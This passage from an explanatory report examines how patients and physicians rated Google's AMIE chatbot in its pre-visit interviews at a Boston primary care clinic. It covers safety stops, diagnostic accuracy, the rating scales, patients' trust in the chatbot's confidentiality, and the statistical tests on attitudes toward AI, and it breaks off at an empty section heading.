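# How patients and physicians reacted to AMIE's pre-visit interviews in the 2026 clinic study

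## What was the AMIE study, and what did patients and physicians do in it?

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a research chatbot that Google developed for medical conversations, using its Gemini language models. Like a physician in the first minutes of a consultation, it asks patients what is wrong, follows up on their answers and draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, but it communicates by text. From April to November 2025, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston, tested AMIE with patients of the hospital's primary care practice, Healthcare Associates. One hundred adults with a new complaint described it to AMIE up to five days before an appointment, and research staff sent a record of the chat to the clinician they were due to see. The researchers wanted to know whether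 these pre-visit interviews were safe and workable in a busy clinic, and what patients and clinicians thought of them.

Before this study, AMIE had been tested only with actors playing patients. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Google's own account of the project, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) call the study their first step beyond synthetic scenarios. AMIE had done well in simulation. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, for instance, it held consultations over several visits per patient, and its plans for tests and treatment were no worse than those of board-certified primary care physicians. But actors work from a prepared case, whereas two of the Boston patients turned out during the chat to want to discuss something other than the complaint in their booking. Google has since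 continued to test AMIE in simulation, and in August 2026 *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) announced a version that conducts these consultations by video.

The researchers released the study as a preprint in March 2026, and The Lancet published the peer-reviewed paper in October. Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google on October 8 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The main numbers seem not to have changed during peer review. Two articles about the Lancet paper, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) and Campbell's *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk* (2026), give the same number of patients as the preprint and the same count of visits for which physicians found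 the material helpful. The only visible difference is in how often a supervising physician had to correct or add to what AMIE had told a patient.

This was a single-arm study, so every participant talked to AMIE and there was no comparison group of patients who had their appointments in the usual way. The researchers registered their main outcomes in advance: the number and type of chats that a supervisor had to end, the quality of AMIE's side of the conversation, and the experiences of patients and clinicians. The design suits those questions reasonably well, but it is much weaker for testing whether a pre-visit interview improves care. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam concede that, without controlled comparisons, the study cannot support numerical claims about AMIE's effect relative to the ordinary workflow. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

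### From the booking to the last survey

When a patient booked an urgent care visit, staff invited them to take part in the study and explained that refusing would not affect their care. The practice uses "urgent care" to mean a prompt appointment, in person or by video, for a new complaint that is not an emergency. Interested patients gave consent by phone to a member of the research team and then completed a consent form online.

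Before the chat, patients filled in a first survey. They reported their age, gender, ethnicity and language, how confident they felt about medical forms and about video calls, and how often they already used chatbots. They also agreed or disagreed with statements from the General Attitudes towards AI Scale (GAAIS), such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous".

Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer for the chat because the supervision would not work on a phone. The patient opened AMIE through a secure link, joined a video call and shared the screen so that a physician, the AI supervisor, could follow every message as it appeared. The supervisor's camera and microphone stayed off during the conversation, but the patient knew that someone was watching. Supervisors later described trouble with passwords, microphone permissions and screen sharing during setup, and some patients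 needed to be talked through it. Once the chat had started, supervisors mostly watched.

AMIE's software moves a conversation through set phases, keeping track of what it has already established. It first asked about the patient's complaint, symptoms elsewhere in the body, earlier illnesses, medication and often illnesses in the family. Between the patient's messages, AMIE produced reasoning that the patient did not see, including a provisional differential diagnosis with a probability for each condition, which it revised as answers came in. Towards the end, it gave the patient a list of possible diagnoses, along with next steps that the clinician might want to discuss at the appointment. It had instructions to leave treatment decisions to the clinician. Sharing possible diagnoses and next steps with patients sets the study apart from most earlier trials of chatbots with real patients, in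 which the software only collected information.

The supervisor could end the chat at any point, and had to do so in four situations:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- significant emotional distress from the interaction with AMIE
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgment
- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient in a safety debrief. The patient then filled in the second survey, which repeated the statements about AI and asked for ratings of the conversation. The rating questions came from the General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire (GMCPQ), on which patients rate a consultation, and from two scales for judging how clinicians communicate, the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES) and the Patient-Centered Communication Best Practices (PCCBP). The order of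 the debrief and survey matters for interpreting the results because patients rated AMIE only after talking with a human physician about the same complaint.

Within days, the patient saw a primary care provider (PCP), who in this study could be an attending physician, a resident (a physician still in training) or a nurse practitioner. Afterwards the patient completed a third survey, which again included the statements about AI. The PCP also received a survey about whether AMIE's material had helped or harmed their preparation, whether they trusted it, and whether it might have changed what they did in the visit. About nine in ten patients completed each of their surveys, while PCPs returned theirs for 60 of 98 visits.

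Such surveys give little sense of why people answered as they did, so the researchers also interviewed 20 patients, the ten PCPs who had seen the most participants, and five of the seven supervisors. At first they interviewed patients after the appointment, but too many dropped out before then, so they moved the later interviews to right after the chat. Some patients had therefore not yet seen their PCP when they were interviewed.

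The first ten patients formed a safety pilot, with five attending physicians as their PCPs. Recruitment then paused while hospital staff read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision worked. They left the protocol unchanged. After 50 chats, AMIE had become slow because the research system was short of computing power, so the team switched its underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the patients' ratings cover two slightly different chatbots, one of which was slower to answer.

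### What the PCP received and what the researchers held back

Before the visit, the PCP received the full transcript of the chat and an automatically generated "pre-visit summary." The PCP saw AMIE's possible diagnoses in the transcript, in the same form as the patient had. AMIE was not connected to the practice's electronic health records, and research staff had to store each transcript securely before emailing it to the PCP. This took time, and some PCPs had no chance to look at the material before the appointment.

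AMIE wrote a management plan for every patient, with its full proposal for tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers showed it to neither the patient nor the PCP. The plan was similar to but separate from the "next steps" at the end of the chat, which some patients received to raise at their appointment, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a news report on the Lancet paper. A PCP who read to the end of such a transcript would have seen those suggestions. The researchers also withheld AMIE's running reasoning, mainly because no PCP would have had time to read it before a visit.

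Eight internal medicine physicians, the clinical evaluators, rated AMIE's plans and differential diagnoses against those of the PCPs without knowing which was which. They found the two similar in overall quality but scored the PCPs' plans higher on practicality and cost. The PCPs had an advantage because they could examine the patient and consult both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. For each case, three of the evaluators also read the chat and rated how well AMIE had conducted it. Some evaluators had also worked as AI supervisors, but none rated a chat they had supervised.

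### Who took part

Healthcare Associates scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. The preprint describes how the study got from those visits to the 98 patients in the analysis.

| Stage | Number | Losses since the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care visits in the period | 1,452 | |
| Patients who consented by phone | 140 | |
| Patients who began a chat | 114 | 20 did not complete the online form; 6 did not turn up for the chat |
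| Patients who completed the chat | 100 | 7 protocol deviations or technical problems on the patient's side; 5 system failures; 2 exclusions during the chat |
| Patients in the analysis | 98 | 2 did not have their appointment |

The last two patients lost from the study missed their visits, but AMIE does not seem to have discouraged either of them from seeing a clinician. The practice had to cancel one woman's video visit because of a state law, as she was outside Massachusetts that day. The other patient's symptoms had gone away. Both saw their PCP later, and the researchers found no harm from the missed visits.

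The study excluded anyone under 18, pregnant patients, patients whose main complaint concerned mental health, and people who needed emergency care. Two patients were excluded during the chat, one with a pregnancy-related concern and one with a mental health concern. In both cases the practice had recorded a different reason for the visit. The computer requirement excluded more people, probably including many older patients.

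The age figures fit that suspicion. Of the 98 patients, 51% were under 50 and 39% were 50 or older; the rest didn't give an age. By comparison, people over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits in the period. The shares of women and White patients were closer to the clinic's usual mix. Women made up 68% of the sample, compared with 74% of urgent care visits, and 49% of participants were White, compared with 52%. Another 26% were Black or African American, 8% Hispanic or Latino and 5% Asian. English was the home language of 86% of participants.

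Among the patients, 38% used chatbots less than once a month or never, and 37% used them several times a week. Almost a quarter (24%) had already asked a chatbot about their own health. So the patients were not all chatbot enthusiasts, although all of them had agreed to an extra conversation with an AI before an appointment they were already going to have.

Seventy-seven PCPs consented to take part: 61 residents, 11 attending physicians and 5 nurse practitioners. Not all of them had a participating patient. Of the 100 patients who completed a chat, 62 had appointments with attending physicians, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners. Attending physicians therefore had an average of between five and six patients each, so the study's findings about PCPs' views depend heavily on a small number of experienced physicians who saw AMIE's summaries repeatedly.

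### Safety stops, corrections and diagnoses

No supervisor stopped a chat on any of the four safety grounds. Supervisors sometimes added to or corrected what AMIE had told a patient, but the sources for the two versions of the study differ on how often. In the preprint, the researchers count three occasions. One supervisor asked more questions and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it gave a future date for a past operation.

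Coverage of the Lancet paper gives a higher count than the preprint's three. Hits Radio reports that AMIE hallucinated, or stated something false as fact, in one conversation and that five conversations needed additional clinical information. Live Well News reports that physicians corrected or added to "as many as six" chats. The six is most likely the sum of those two figures, with "as many as" allowing for the hallucination having occurred in one of the five. The wrong operation date is probably the hallucination. If so, supervisors had something to correct or add in five or six chats, roughly one in every sixteen to twenty, and the preprint either undercounted or used a narrower definition. Hits Radio does not describe the five additions, so it is unclear whether any of them would have mattered to a patient without a supervisor.

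Eight weeks after each visit, three internists reviewed the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%). The 90% counts any match among the first seven conditions on the list, though Campbell presents it as the share of patients whom AMIE diagnosed correctly. A list of seven possible conditions helps a PCP before a visit in a different way than a single diagnosis would.

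## How did patients rate their conversations with AMIE?

Patients mostly liked talking to AMIE. Of the 98 patients in the analysis, 89 returned the survey that followed the chat. On all but two of the rating questions, a majority of those who answered with a rating gave a favorable one. They were less enthusiastic than both the physicians who later read the same conversations and the actors who had played patients in Google's simulations.

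The study's preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), shows the patients' answers in a bar chart and describes them in words, mostly as majorities and thresholds. It gives exact counts only for the ratings by the clinical evaluators, the physicians who rated the transcripts. The description shows which questions patients answered most favorably, but not how large most of the differences were.

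### The rating scales

Patients rated AMIE using a version of the GMCPQ, a questionnaire from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Patients normally use it to rate a doctor after a consultation, so the Boston version referred to "this chatbot" instead of the doctor. Patients rated AMIE on seven skills, such as "being polite" and "listening to you," on a scale from "poor" through "satisfactory" to "very good." They then agreed or disagreed with two statements, one about confidentiality and one about honesty. They also answered yes, no or "not sure" to "I am confident about this chatbot's ability to provide care" and "I would be completely happy to interact with this chatbot again." For any GMCPQ question, patients could instead mark that it did not apply or that they felt unable to judge.

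Medical educators use PACES to assess physicians in training. Much of it concerns technique, such as whether a physician takes a systematic medication history, and the researchers left that part to the clinical evaluators. Patients rated AMIE from 1 to 5 on how well it addressed their concerns, checked their understanding, showed empathy and looked after their welfare. For the first three, a 1 meant "does not do this at all" and a 5 meant "does this perfectly." For welfare, a 1 meant that AMIE caused discomfort and put the patient's safety at risk, and a 5 meant that it was respectful and sensitive and ensured the patient's comfort, safety and dignity.

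Patients answered one question from the PCCBP, rating how well AMIE had fostered a relationship with them on a scale from "very poor" to "excellent."

### How patients answered

| Question | Patients' answers in the preprint |
|---|---|
| GMCPQ: being polite; making you feel at ease; listening to you; explaining your condition and treatment | Among the highest ratings |
| GMCPQ: assessing your medical condition | Favorable majority |
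| GMCPQ: involving you in decisions about your treatment; providing or arranging treatment for you | Lower ratings, but a favorable majority among those who gave one; over 20% could not rate |
| GMCPQ: confidence in AMIE's ability to provide care; happy to interact with it again | Favorable majority among those who gave a rating; over 20% could not rate |
| GMCPQ: keeping information confidential; being honest and trustworthy | Less than half favorable |
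| PACES: all four questions | Favorable majority on each |
| PCCBP: fostering a relationship | Favorable majority |

On every GMCPQ question, fewer than 10% of patients gave an unfavorable answer, or at most eight of 89. Even on confidentiality and honesty, most patients who didn't give a favorable rating gave a neutral one. According to Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, the chart shows most responses from both patients and evaluators in the top category, "very favorable."

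The favorable majorities may also understate how content patients were. Brodeur and colleagues sort the answers into favorable, unfavorable and neither, and "satisfactory", the middle option for the seven skills, presumably counts as neither. If so, the favorable share for listening, for example, excludes patients who rated AMIE satisfactory.

The AI supervisors may have raised patients' ratings of how well AMIE explained things, because they debriefed patients before the survey. They corrected or added to so few chats that they are unlikely to have fixed many bad explanations. But a patient who had just read a list of possible diagnoses might well feel better about it after a few minutes with a physician who raised no objection. The survey did little to separate the two experiences, and its final request for comments covered both the AI and the debrief.

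Patients never rated their PCPs on these scales, so we cannot tell whether they found AMIE more polite or a better listener than the clinician they saw a few days later. The survey after the appointment included statements that AMIE had asked appropriate questions, that the patient had felt comfortable describing symptoms to it, and that the conversation had been helpful. Brodeur and colleagues do not report the answers, which could have shown whether patients still thought well of the conversation after the visit.

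### The patients who could not rate AMIE

On four GMCPQ questions, more than a fifth of patients marked "cannot rate" or "does not apply." Brodeur and colleagues leave these answers out when they say that a majority was favorable. Of the 89 patients who returned the survey, at most 71 gave a rating on each of these questions. A favorable majority could therefore be as few as 36 patients, or 40% of everyone who returned the survey.

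Leaving out the "does not apply" answers is clearly right for the two questions about treatment. Treatment was the clinician's job, and patients who gave that answer had understood this correctly. Other patients may have rated AMIE lower for not handling it. That probably explains the lower ratings on these questions, which are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the conversation.

The other two questions are harder to interpret. Brodeur and colleagues regard both as a poor fit for the study. This seems reasonable for the question about confidence in AMIE's ability to provide care, because AMIE did not provide care in the usual sense. It seems less reasonable for the question about using AMIE again, because anyone who has just talked to a chatbot can presumably say whether they would be happy to do it again, and undecided patients could choose "not sure". Perhaps some patients thought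 the question was about a service that didn't exist outside the study. Others may have preferred not to say no. Most patients who gave an answer would be happy to use AMIE again, but it is unclear whether the same is true of most of the 89 patients overall.

### Why physicians gave AMIE higher marks

The clinical evaluators rated AMIE's conversations highly. Three evaluators marked each conversation, and the researchers used the median, or middle, mark. AMIE got the top mark for drawing out the main complaint in 97 of 98 cases, and for explaining things clearly in all 95 cases where the evaluators thought the question applied. It was weakest at asking about patients' background. The evaluators found its questions about family history inadequate in four cases, about past illnesses in two and about medication in one. They marked family history as not applicable in another 43 cases, which Brodeur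 and colleagues take to mean that AMIE could acceptably skip it.

Evaluators and patients answered five of the same questions, the four from PACES and the one on fostering a relationship. The evaluators gave higher ratings on all five.

| Question | What the top mark meant for evaluators | What it meant for patients | Cases with top mark from evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing concerns | "Seeks, detects, acknowledges and attempts to address patient's concerns" | "Does this perfectly" | 98 of 98 |
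| Confirming understanding | "Confirms patient's knowledge and understanding" | "Does this perfectly" | 96 of 98 |
| Empathy | "Extremely empathic" | "Does this perfectly" | 92 of 98 |
| Welfare | Respect, sensitivity, comfort, safety and dignity | The same | 96 of 98 |
| Fostering a relationship | "Excellent" | "Excellent" | 85 of 98 |

Brodeur and colleagues point out that patients and physicians often disagree about medical encounters. They cite a 2020 review by Röttele and colleagues, which found little correlation between the two groups' ratings of communication. But a low correlation only means that the encounters patients rate highest are often not the ones physicians rate highest. It doesn't explain why physicians would give higher ratings than patients, let alone on every question.

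Different wording on the two rating scales probably explains part of the difference between evaluators' and patients' ratings. An evaluator could give a 5 for addressing concerns if AMIE noticed the patient's concerns and tried to deal with them, whereas a patient had to think it had done so perfectly. The scales for confirming understanding differed in the same way. A careful patient could therefore agree with an evaluator about everything that happened in the chat and still give it a 4. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because evaluators were also more positive about welfare and the relationship, where the top labels were the same for both groups.

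Using medians also makes the evaluators' results look better, because AMIE got the top mark in a case if at least two of the three evaluators gave it. If each evaluator independently gave the top mark 80% of the time, the published count would show it in about 90% of cases. So although AMIE got the top mark for addressing concerns in all 98 cases, a fair number of individual evaluators may have rated it lower. Patients' ratings were not smoothed this way, because only one patient rated each chat.

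The initials of all eight evaluators match those of physicians on the preprint's author list, so they had some stake in the success of the system they were judging. The blinding that Brodeur and colleagues describe can only apply to the diagnoses and management plans, because all the conversations were AMIE's and the questions on the evaluators' form referred to "the AI" throughout.

Brodeur and colleagues explain the physicians' enthusiasm more charitably, suggesting that physicians know how incomplete ordinary history-taking can be. Earlier research found that physicians often miss important parts of a history and interrupt patients within seconds. By comparison, a transcript in which AMIE lets the patient finish and then covers every relevant topic would look very good to them. Patients may care less about completeness, especially if they have to type all the answers.

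The evaluators also saw only transcripts, which do not show how long patients waited for each reply or how much effort typing took. Slow replies were a problem until the researchers switched to a faster model. Supervisors reported that older patients often needed a long time because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medications to discuss. Comparing patients' ratings before and after the switch could help show whether the delays mattered, but Brodeur and colleagues do not report that comparison. It would also be hard to interpret, since the faster model might have been slightly worse at conversation.

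These explanations could all be true, and without the patients' exact figures we can't tell how much of the gap each one accounts for. Some of the gap is probably real. Physicians can better judge whether AMIE covered the right topics and explained them accurately, but the patients' lower ratings deserve more weight on empathy and on whether the conversation was comfortable.

### Patients compared with actors

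Actors had rated AMIE on much the same questions in earlier simulations. In one, which Nature published in 2025, they consulted both AMIE and primary care physicians by text chat. When the preprint came out, PYMNTS's *Google Claims Healthcare AI More Empathetic, Accurate Than Real-Life Doctors* reported that the actors rated AMIE above the physicians on 24 of 26 aspects of the conversation, including politeness and coming across as honest. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they do not normally consult with patients by text.

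Brodeur and colleagues say the Boston patients gave lower PACES ratings than the actors had, and suggest that this may reflect the limits of simulation. Elsewhere in the same discussion, they call the patients' ratings consistent with the simulations except on trust, where the real-world results were worse. Both statements could be true if the differences on the other questions were small.

Physician evaluators, by contrast, rated AMIE's conversations more highly in the clinic than their counterparts had in the simulation, which used an older model. If AMIE had coped badly with real patients, the physicians would likely have noticed it in the transcripts, so the actors were probably an easier audience. An actor has no symptoms to worry about, knows the case in advance, and has nothing at stake in whether the answer is right. The actors may also have rated AMIE more highly because they could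 compare it with a physician who typed replies, while the Boston patients could compare it only with their memories of ordinary appointments.

The simulations correctly predicted that people would find AMIE polite and easy to talk to. But they were poor at predicting how highly real patients would rate it, and especially how much patients would trust it.

### What 20 patients told the interviewers

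Twenty patients discussed the experience at greater length in remote interviews with the study team. Sixteen were women. Eleven were White, three were Black or African American, and two were Asian. The group had a larger share of women and a smaller share of Black participants than the full set of patients in the analysis.

The researchers asked patients for an interview when recruiting them for the chat, so patients agreed to one before they knew whether they would like AMIE. This removes one common source of bias, but dropouts may have reintroduced it. Patients with little to say about AMIE, or little good to say, may have been the most likely to drop out before their interviews.

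Curiosity about a new technology was one of the main reasons interviewees took part. They also hoped to get more out of a short appointment by sorting out their thoughts beforehand and giving the clinician more background. The researchers offered participants $25 for the chat and another $25 for the interview, then raised the payments to $50 midway through the study because recruitment was slow. Brodeur and colleagues do not list money among the motives patients mentioned, though it presumably helped recruitment.

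Interviewees recalled being skeptical at first about what AMIE could do, but many changed their minds during the conversation and ended up praising it. The detail of the questions seems to have won them over. Patients are used to filling in a checklist or standard questionnaire before a visit, either through the clinic's website or with a member of staff, and they liked that AMIE let them describe their problem specifically. This fits with how AMIE chose its questions, which depended on what the patient had already written and which diagnoses were still possible.

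Patients who were interviewed often called AMIE empathetic and human-like, and said it made them feel understood and validated. Some of the appeal came from not talking to a person. Patients found AMIE approachable and felt less of the intimidation and pressure they associated with clinical settings. The five supervisors interviewed also thought the conversations went well, but said that so much validation from a chatbot might reinforce the fears of someone anxious about their health. They raised this as a hypothetical risk and did not report that it had happened.

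Interviewees also appreciated AMIE's plain language. The survey had a separate question about whether AMIE's writing was understandable, with three answers from "very understandable" to "not understandable." Brodeur and colleagues do not report the results, so the interviews are the main evidence from patients on this point. To join the study, participants had to have English as the primary language on their health record.

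The interviews are more useful for explaining the ratings than for confirming them. The researchers analyzed notes from the sessions using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers group people's remarks into themes and openly rely on their own judgment. They write that "many" patients praised AMIE and that participants "frequently" found it empathetic, but they give no numbers. They also don't quote any patient directly, so it is hard to tell how strong the praise was or whether anyone disliked the conversation.

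However, interviewees doubted that AMIE could manage complex or high-risk problems, and they thought it should handle only primary care questions, not emergencies. The study had excluded emergencies, so they had no experience of using AMIE in one.

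## Did patients trust AMIE, and did it change their view of AI?

Fewer than half of the patients agreed that AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half agreed that it was honest and trustworthy. Yet patients viewed AI more favorably after the chat than before it, and they still did after seeing their PCP. Both results come from the preprint. The peer-reviewed Lancet paper probably also reports low trust ratings, because *Google testa chatbot médico em pacientes reais* (Fraga, 2026), a Brazilian report on that paper, still describes trust as a problem.

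The two results are fairly easy to reconcile because the improved scores reflect opinions of AI in general, while the low ratings concern one chatbot and, in part, what happens to the data after the conversation.

### Confidentiality and honesty

In the survey after the chat, patients rated both statements, one on confidentiality and one on honesty, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." Brodeur and colleagues do not give the counts, but their description narrows the possible range. If all 89 patients who returned the survey rated the confidentiality statement, at most 44 agreed that AMIE would keep their information private, at most eight disagreed, and at least 37 were neutral. The same limits apply to honesty. So most of the patients who did not say they trusted AMIE were neutral rather than distrustful.

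That is a sensible answer on confidentiality. A patient can tell from a conversation whether AMIE is polite or thorough, but not where the text goes afterwards. It went to several people besides the supervisor and the PCP. The hospital kept each transcript temporarily in secure cloud storage, where a staff member removed identifying details by hand. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, checked the result before the hospital passed the transcript to Google for analysis. Patients had signed an authorization under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But a patient who knew all this and took "confidential" literally might hesitate to agree with the statement, even without objecting to the arrangement.

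Honesty was hard to judge for a different reason. Patients answered before they saw their PCP, so they did not yet know whether a clinician would agree with AMIE's possible diagnoses. The researchers did not repeat the question after the visit, when patients would have had more evidence. The wording may also have puzzled some people, because it is not obvious what it means for a chatbot to be honest. AMIE can get the date of an operation wrong without lying, and a patient could find it accurate but still not want to call it honest.

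Confidentiality mattered less to the actors in Google's simulations because the medical details they typed belonged to invented patients. This may be one reason they trusted AMIE more.

### How the GAAIS works

Schepman and Rodway published the General Attitudes towards AI Scale in 2020. The Boston researchers used nine statements, several of them about healthcare. Patients answered each on the same five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," in all three surveys, which they took before the chat, after it and after the visit.

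The scale has two sub-scales, one for how useful people think AI is and one for their concerns about it. Judging by their wording, six of the nine statements cover utility and three cover concerns. For each survey, the researchers averaged a patient's answers into a score between 1 and 5. The three unfavorable statements presumably count in reverse, so a patient who strongly disagrees that AI is dangerous gets a 5 for that statement. A higher score on the concerns sub-scale would then mean fewer concerns.

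The table shows how this would work for an invented patient. The statements are paraphrased from the survey, but the answers are made up.

| Statement | Sub-scale | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can give patients new opportunities in healthcare | Utility | Agree (4) | Agree (4) |
| I am impressed by what AI can do | Utility | Agree (4) | Strongly agree (5) |
| I am interested in using AI regularly | Utility | Neutral (3) | Neutral (3) |
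| AI can be good for people's wellbeing | Utility | Agree (4) | Agree (4) |
| Using AI is pleasant | Utility | Neutral (3) | Agree (4) |
| I would interact with AI as a patient | Utility | Neutral (3) | Agree (4) |
| Hospitals and medicine use AI unethically | Concerns | Neutral (3) | Neutral (3) |
| AI makes many errors | Concerns | Agree (2) | Neutral (3) |
| AI is dangerous | Concerns | Neutral (3) | Disagree (4) |
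| **Overall score** | | **29 ÷ 9 = 3.22** | **34 ÷ 9 = 3.78** |

This patient's answers moved one step on five statements, which raised the overall score by 0.56 points. The utility score rose from 3.5 to 4, and the concerns score from 2.67 to 3.33.

The two later surveys added five favorable statements about AI, including that it is "capable and qualified" to have a meaningful clinical conversation with the patient. Brodeur and colleagues say they averaged all the items on the scale. They presumably meant the nine that patients saw every time, because including the five extra statements in the later averages would have made the scores hard to compare.

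### What the statistical tests show

The researchers compared scores across the three surveys using only patients who completed all three. Given how many patients returned each survey, that group included between 71 and 88 people.

They began with a Friedman test, which checks whether scores differ between any of the three surveys. It ranks each patient's three scores from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest), and tied scores get the average of their ranks. If the invented patient still scored 3.78 after the visit, the ranks would be 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the timing of the survey made no difference, each survey's average rank across all patients would be about 2. To get the test statistic, the researchers subtract 2 from each survey's average rank, square the results, add them up and multiply by the number of patients, with a correction for ties. For example, 80 patients with average ranks of 1.6, 2.2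 and 2.2 would give 80 × (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 19.2 before that correction. Chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in 10,000 times.

The p-value was below 0.001, meaning that if opinions had not shifted between surveys, differences at least as large as those observed would occur less than one time in 1,000.

A Friedman test cannot show which surveys differ, so the researchers followed it with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare two surveys at a time. The test ranks the changes in patients' scores by size, ignoring direction and leaving out patients whose scores stayed the same. It then adds up the ranks for increases and decreases separately. If one total is much larger than the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

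Scores rose between the first survey and the one after the chat, with p-values below 0.001 for the overall scale and each sub-scale. They showed no clear change between the chat and the end of the visit (p = 0.86 overall, 0.90 for utility and 0.93 for concerns). A p-value of 0.86 means that if the visit had no effect on opinions, ordinary variation would still produce a difference at least that large 86% of the time. Individual opinions may still have changed, because some patients could have warmed to AI after the visit while others cooled, largely canceling each other out.

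The improvement lasted through the visit, which still counts in AMIE's favor. By then, patients had heard from a clinician about the same complaint and could compare that with AMIE's suggestions. But the visit came no more than five days after the chat, so the result is weak evidence of what patients thought a few months later.

The p-values also do not show how much opinions improved. Suppose that 12 of 80 patients each raised their answer to one statement by one step, and no other answers changed. The average score across all statements would rise by less than 0.02 points on a five-point scale, but the Wilcoxon test would still give a p-value below 0.001 because every change went in the same direction. Real answers are noisier, so the actual improvement was almost certainly larger, but it could still have been small. Brodeur and colleagues plot the scores in a chart without stating the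 averages or the size of the change. They also do not say whether the improvement came mainly from patients who rarely or never used chatbots, who presumably had the most to learn.

### How both results can be true

None of the nine statements is about privacy, so patients could become more positive about AI without becoming more confident that AMIE would protect their data. The invented patient in the table, for example, could have been neutral on both questions about trust in AMIE.

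The GAAIS result is also a change over time, whereas the trust ratings come from a single survey. Nobody asked patients before the chat whether they expected AMIE to be honest or to keep their information confidential, so their trust in it may have risen or fallen.

In their discussion, Brodeur and colleagues write that "trust increased" on the GAAIS, and they take this as early evidence that experience with the technology builds trust. But none of the scale's nine statements is about trust. The closest is probably the one about being willing to interact with AI as a patient, and people can be willing to use something they only partly trust. One of the five added statements would have been a better measure: that AI looks out for what is important to the patient and would not knowingly do anything to hurt them. But patients first saw that statement after the chat, so there are no earlier answers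 for comparison, and the preprint does not report the later ones.

Patients may not have distinguished AMIE from AI in general when they answered. The last survey's instructions mentioned AMIE by name, although its statements were about artificial intelligence. Someone who has just finished a chat with AMIE will probably think of it when asked whether using AI is pleasant. If so, part of the improvement reflects how much patients liked AMIE, and the contrast with the trust ratings is real. Patients were impressed by AMIE and worried less about AI, but the conversation had given them little reason to feel surer about their data.

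### What patients wanted to know, and where they wanted limits

The interviews fit this explanation. Patients who praised AMIE still worried about data privacy, and they wanted more openness about how their information would reach their PCP and what safeguards were in place. Brodeur and colleagues connect these requests with a future in which clinics use a system like AMIE outside a study, without the explicit consent process the Boston patients went through.

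A clinic could do a fair amount to ease patients' worries about their data by explaining who will read the transcript, how long the clinic will store it and whether the company that runs the chatbot will receive a copy. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because Brodeur and colleagues do not say what patients feared might happen to their data, or whether it mattered to them that Google had developed AMIE. Patients who worry about hackers need different reassurance from patients who object to a technology company having their medical history at all.

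The supervisors shared the interviewees' doubts about using AMIE for complex problems and emergencies, even though they had watched it perform well. They said it might misjudge how urgent a case was, and might produce long lists of possible diagnoses for complicated cases.

The study offers little evidence on whether these doubts are justified, because no participant turned out to need emergency care. According to Brodeur and colleagues, Google has trained AMIE to suggest immediate action, such as a visit to the emergency room, but the study could not show how reliably it does so with real patients.

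Limiting AMIE to suitable cases may also be difficult. The study excluded two patients during the chat even though they had passed the screening. In routine use without a supervisor, the software would have to detect such cases itself.

### How this compares with other research

Users of other health chatbots also seem to like them for reasons that have little to do with data security. Brodeur and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Moore and colleagues interviewed patients who had used a chatbot built into a health system's electronic records. Most found it helpful. Some said they trusted it more because it was convenient and did not judge them, especially in groups with a history of distrusting the health care system. The AMIE interviewees similarly described feeling less intimidated than they would in a clinic. The preprint does not break the ratings down by ethnicity, so we don't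 know whether Black patients in Boston trusted AMIE more or less than others did.

In a related study from the same year, Dellavalle and colleagues found that patients were especially drawn to a chatbot for administrative or sensitive tasks. This makes confidentiality more important, because patients may type embarrassing things to a chatbot that they would find harder to say to a doctor, and those are the things they would least want anyone else to see.

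Surveys of the wider public get very different results depending on the question. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, report that only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI. Rodman also co-wrote that article. A month later, Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reported that most Americans are comfortable with AI weighing in on their care as long as human oversight remains. That condition may explain much of the difference. The Boston patients had plenty of human oversight, so their more favorable view of AI may not carry over to a chatbot that works alone.

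Brodeur and colleagues also cite research suggesting that patients' trust in medical AI comes from their relationships with their own clinicians. If that is right, AMIE had a considerable advantage, because the patients already belonged to the practice, and the practice invited them through its online portal. Even so, fewer than half said AMIE would keep their information confidential. A company offering the same chatbot directly to the public would probably find it harder to win trust.

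Higher ratings might not have been better, though. Shekar and colleagues reported in 2025 that people trust medical advice from AI too much, even when its accuracy is low. The Boston patients had seen one conversation each and did not know how often AMIE was wrong, so many of those who answered "neutral" on honesty may just have been careful.

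## How useful did physicians find the summaries?

PCPs returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits in the analysis. In 16 of those surveys, they said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's material before the appointment. In the other 44, the PCP had read the material and gave an opinion of it, and 33 of these (75%) rated it helpful for preparing.

The counts come from the preprint, and Live Well News gives the same figure, 33 of 44, for the Lancet paper. PCPs who read the material mostly liked it, but in more than a quarter of the returned surveys the PCP had not read it, and another 38 visits have no survey.

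### What the PCPs answered

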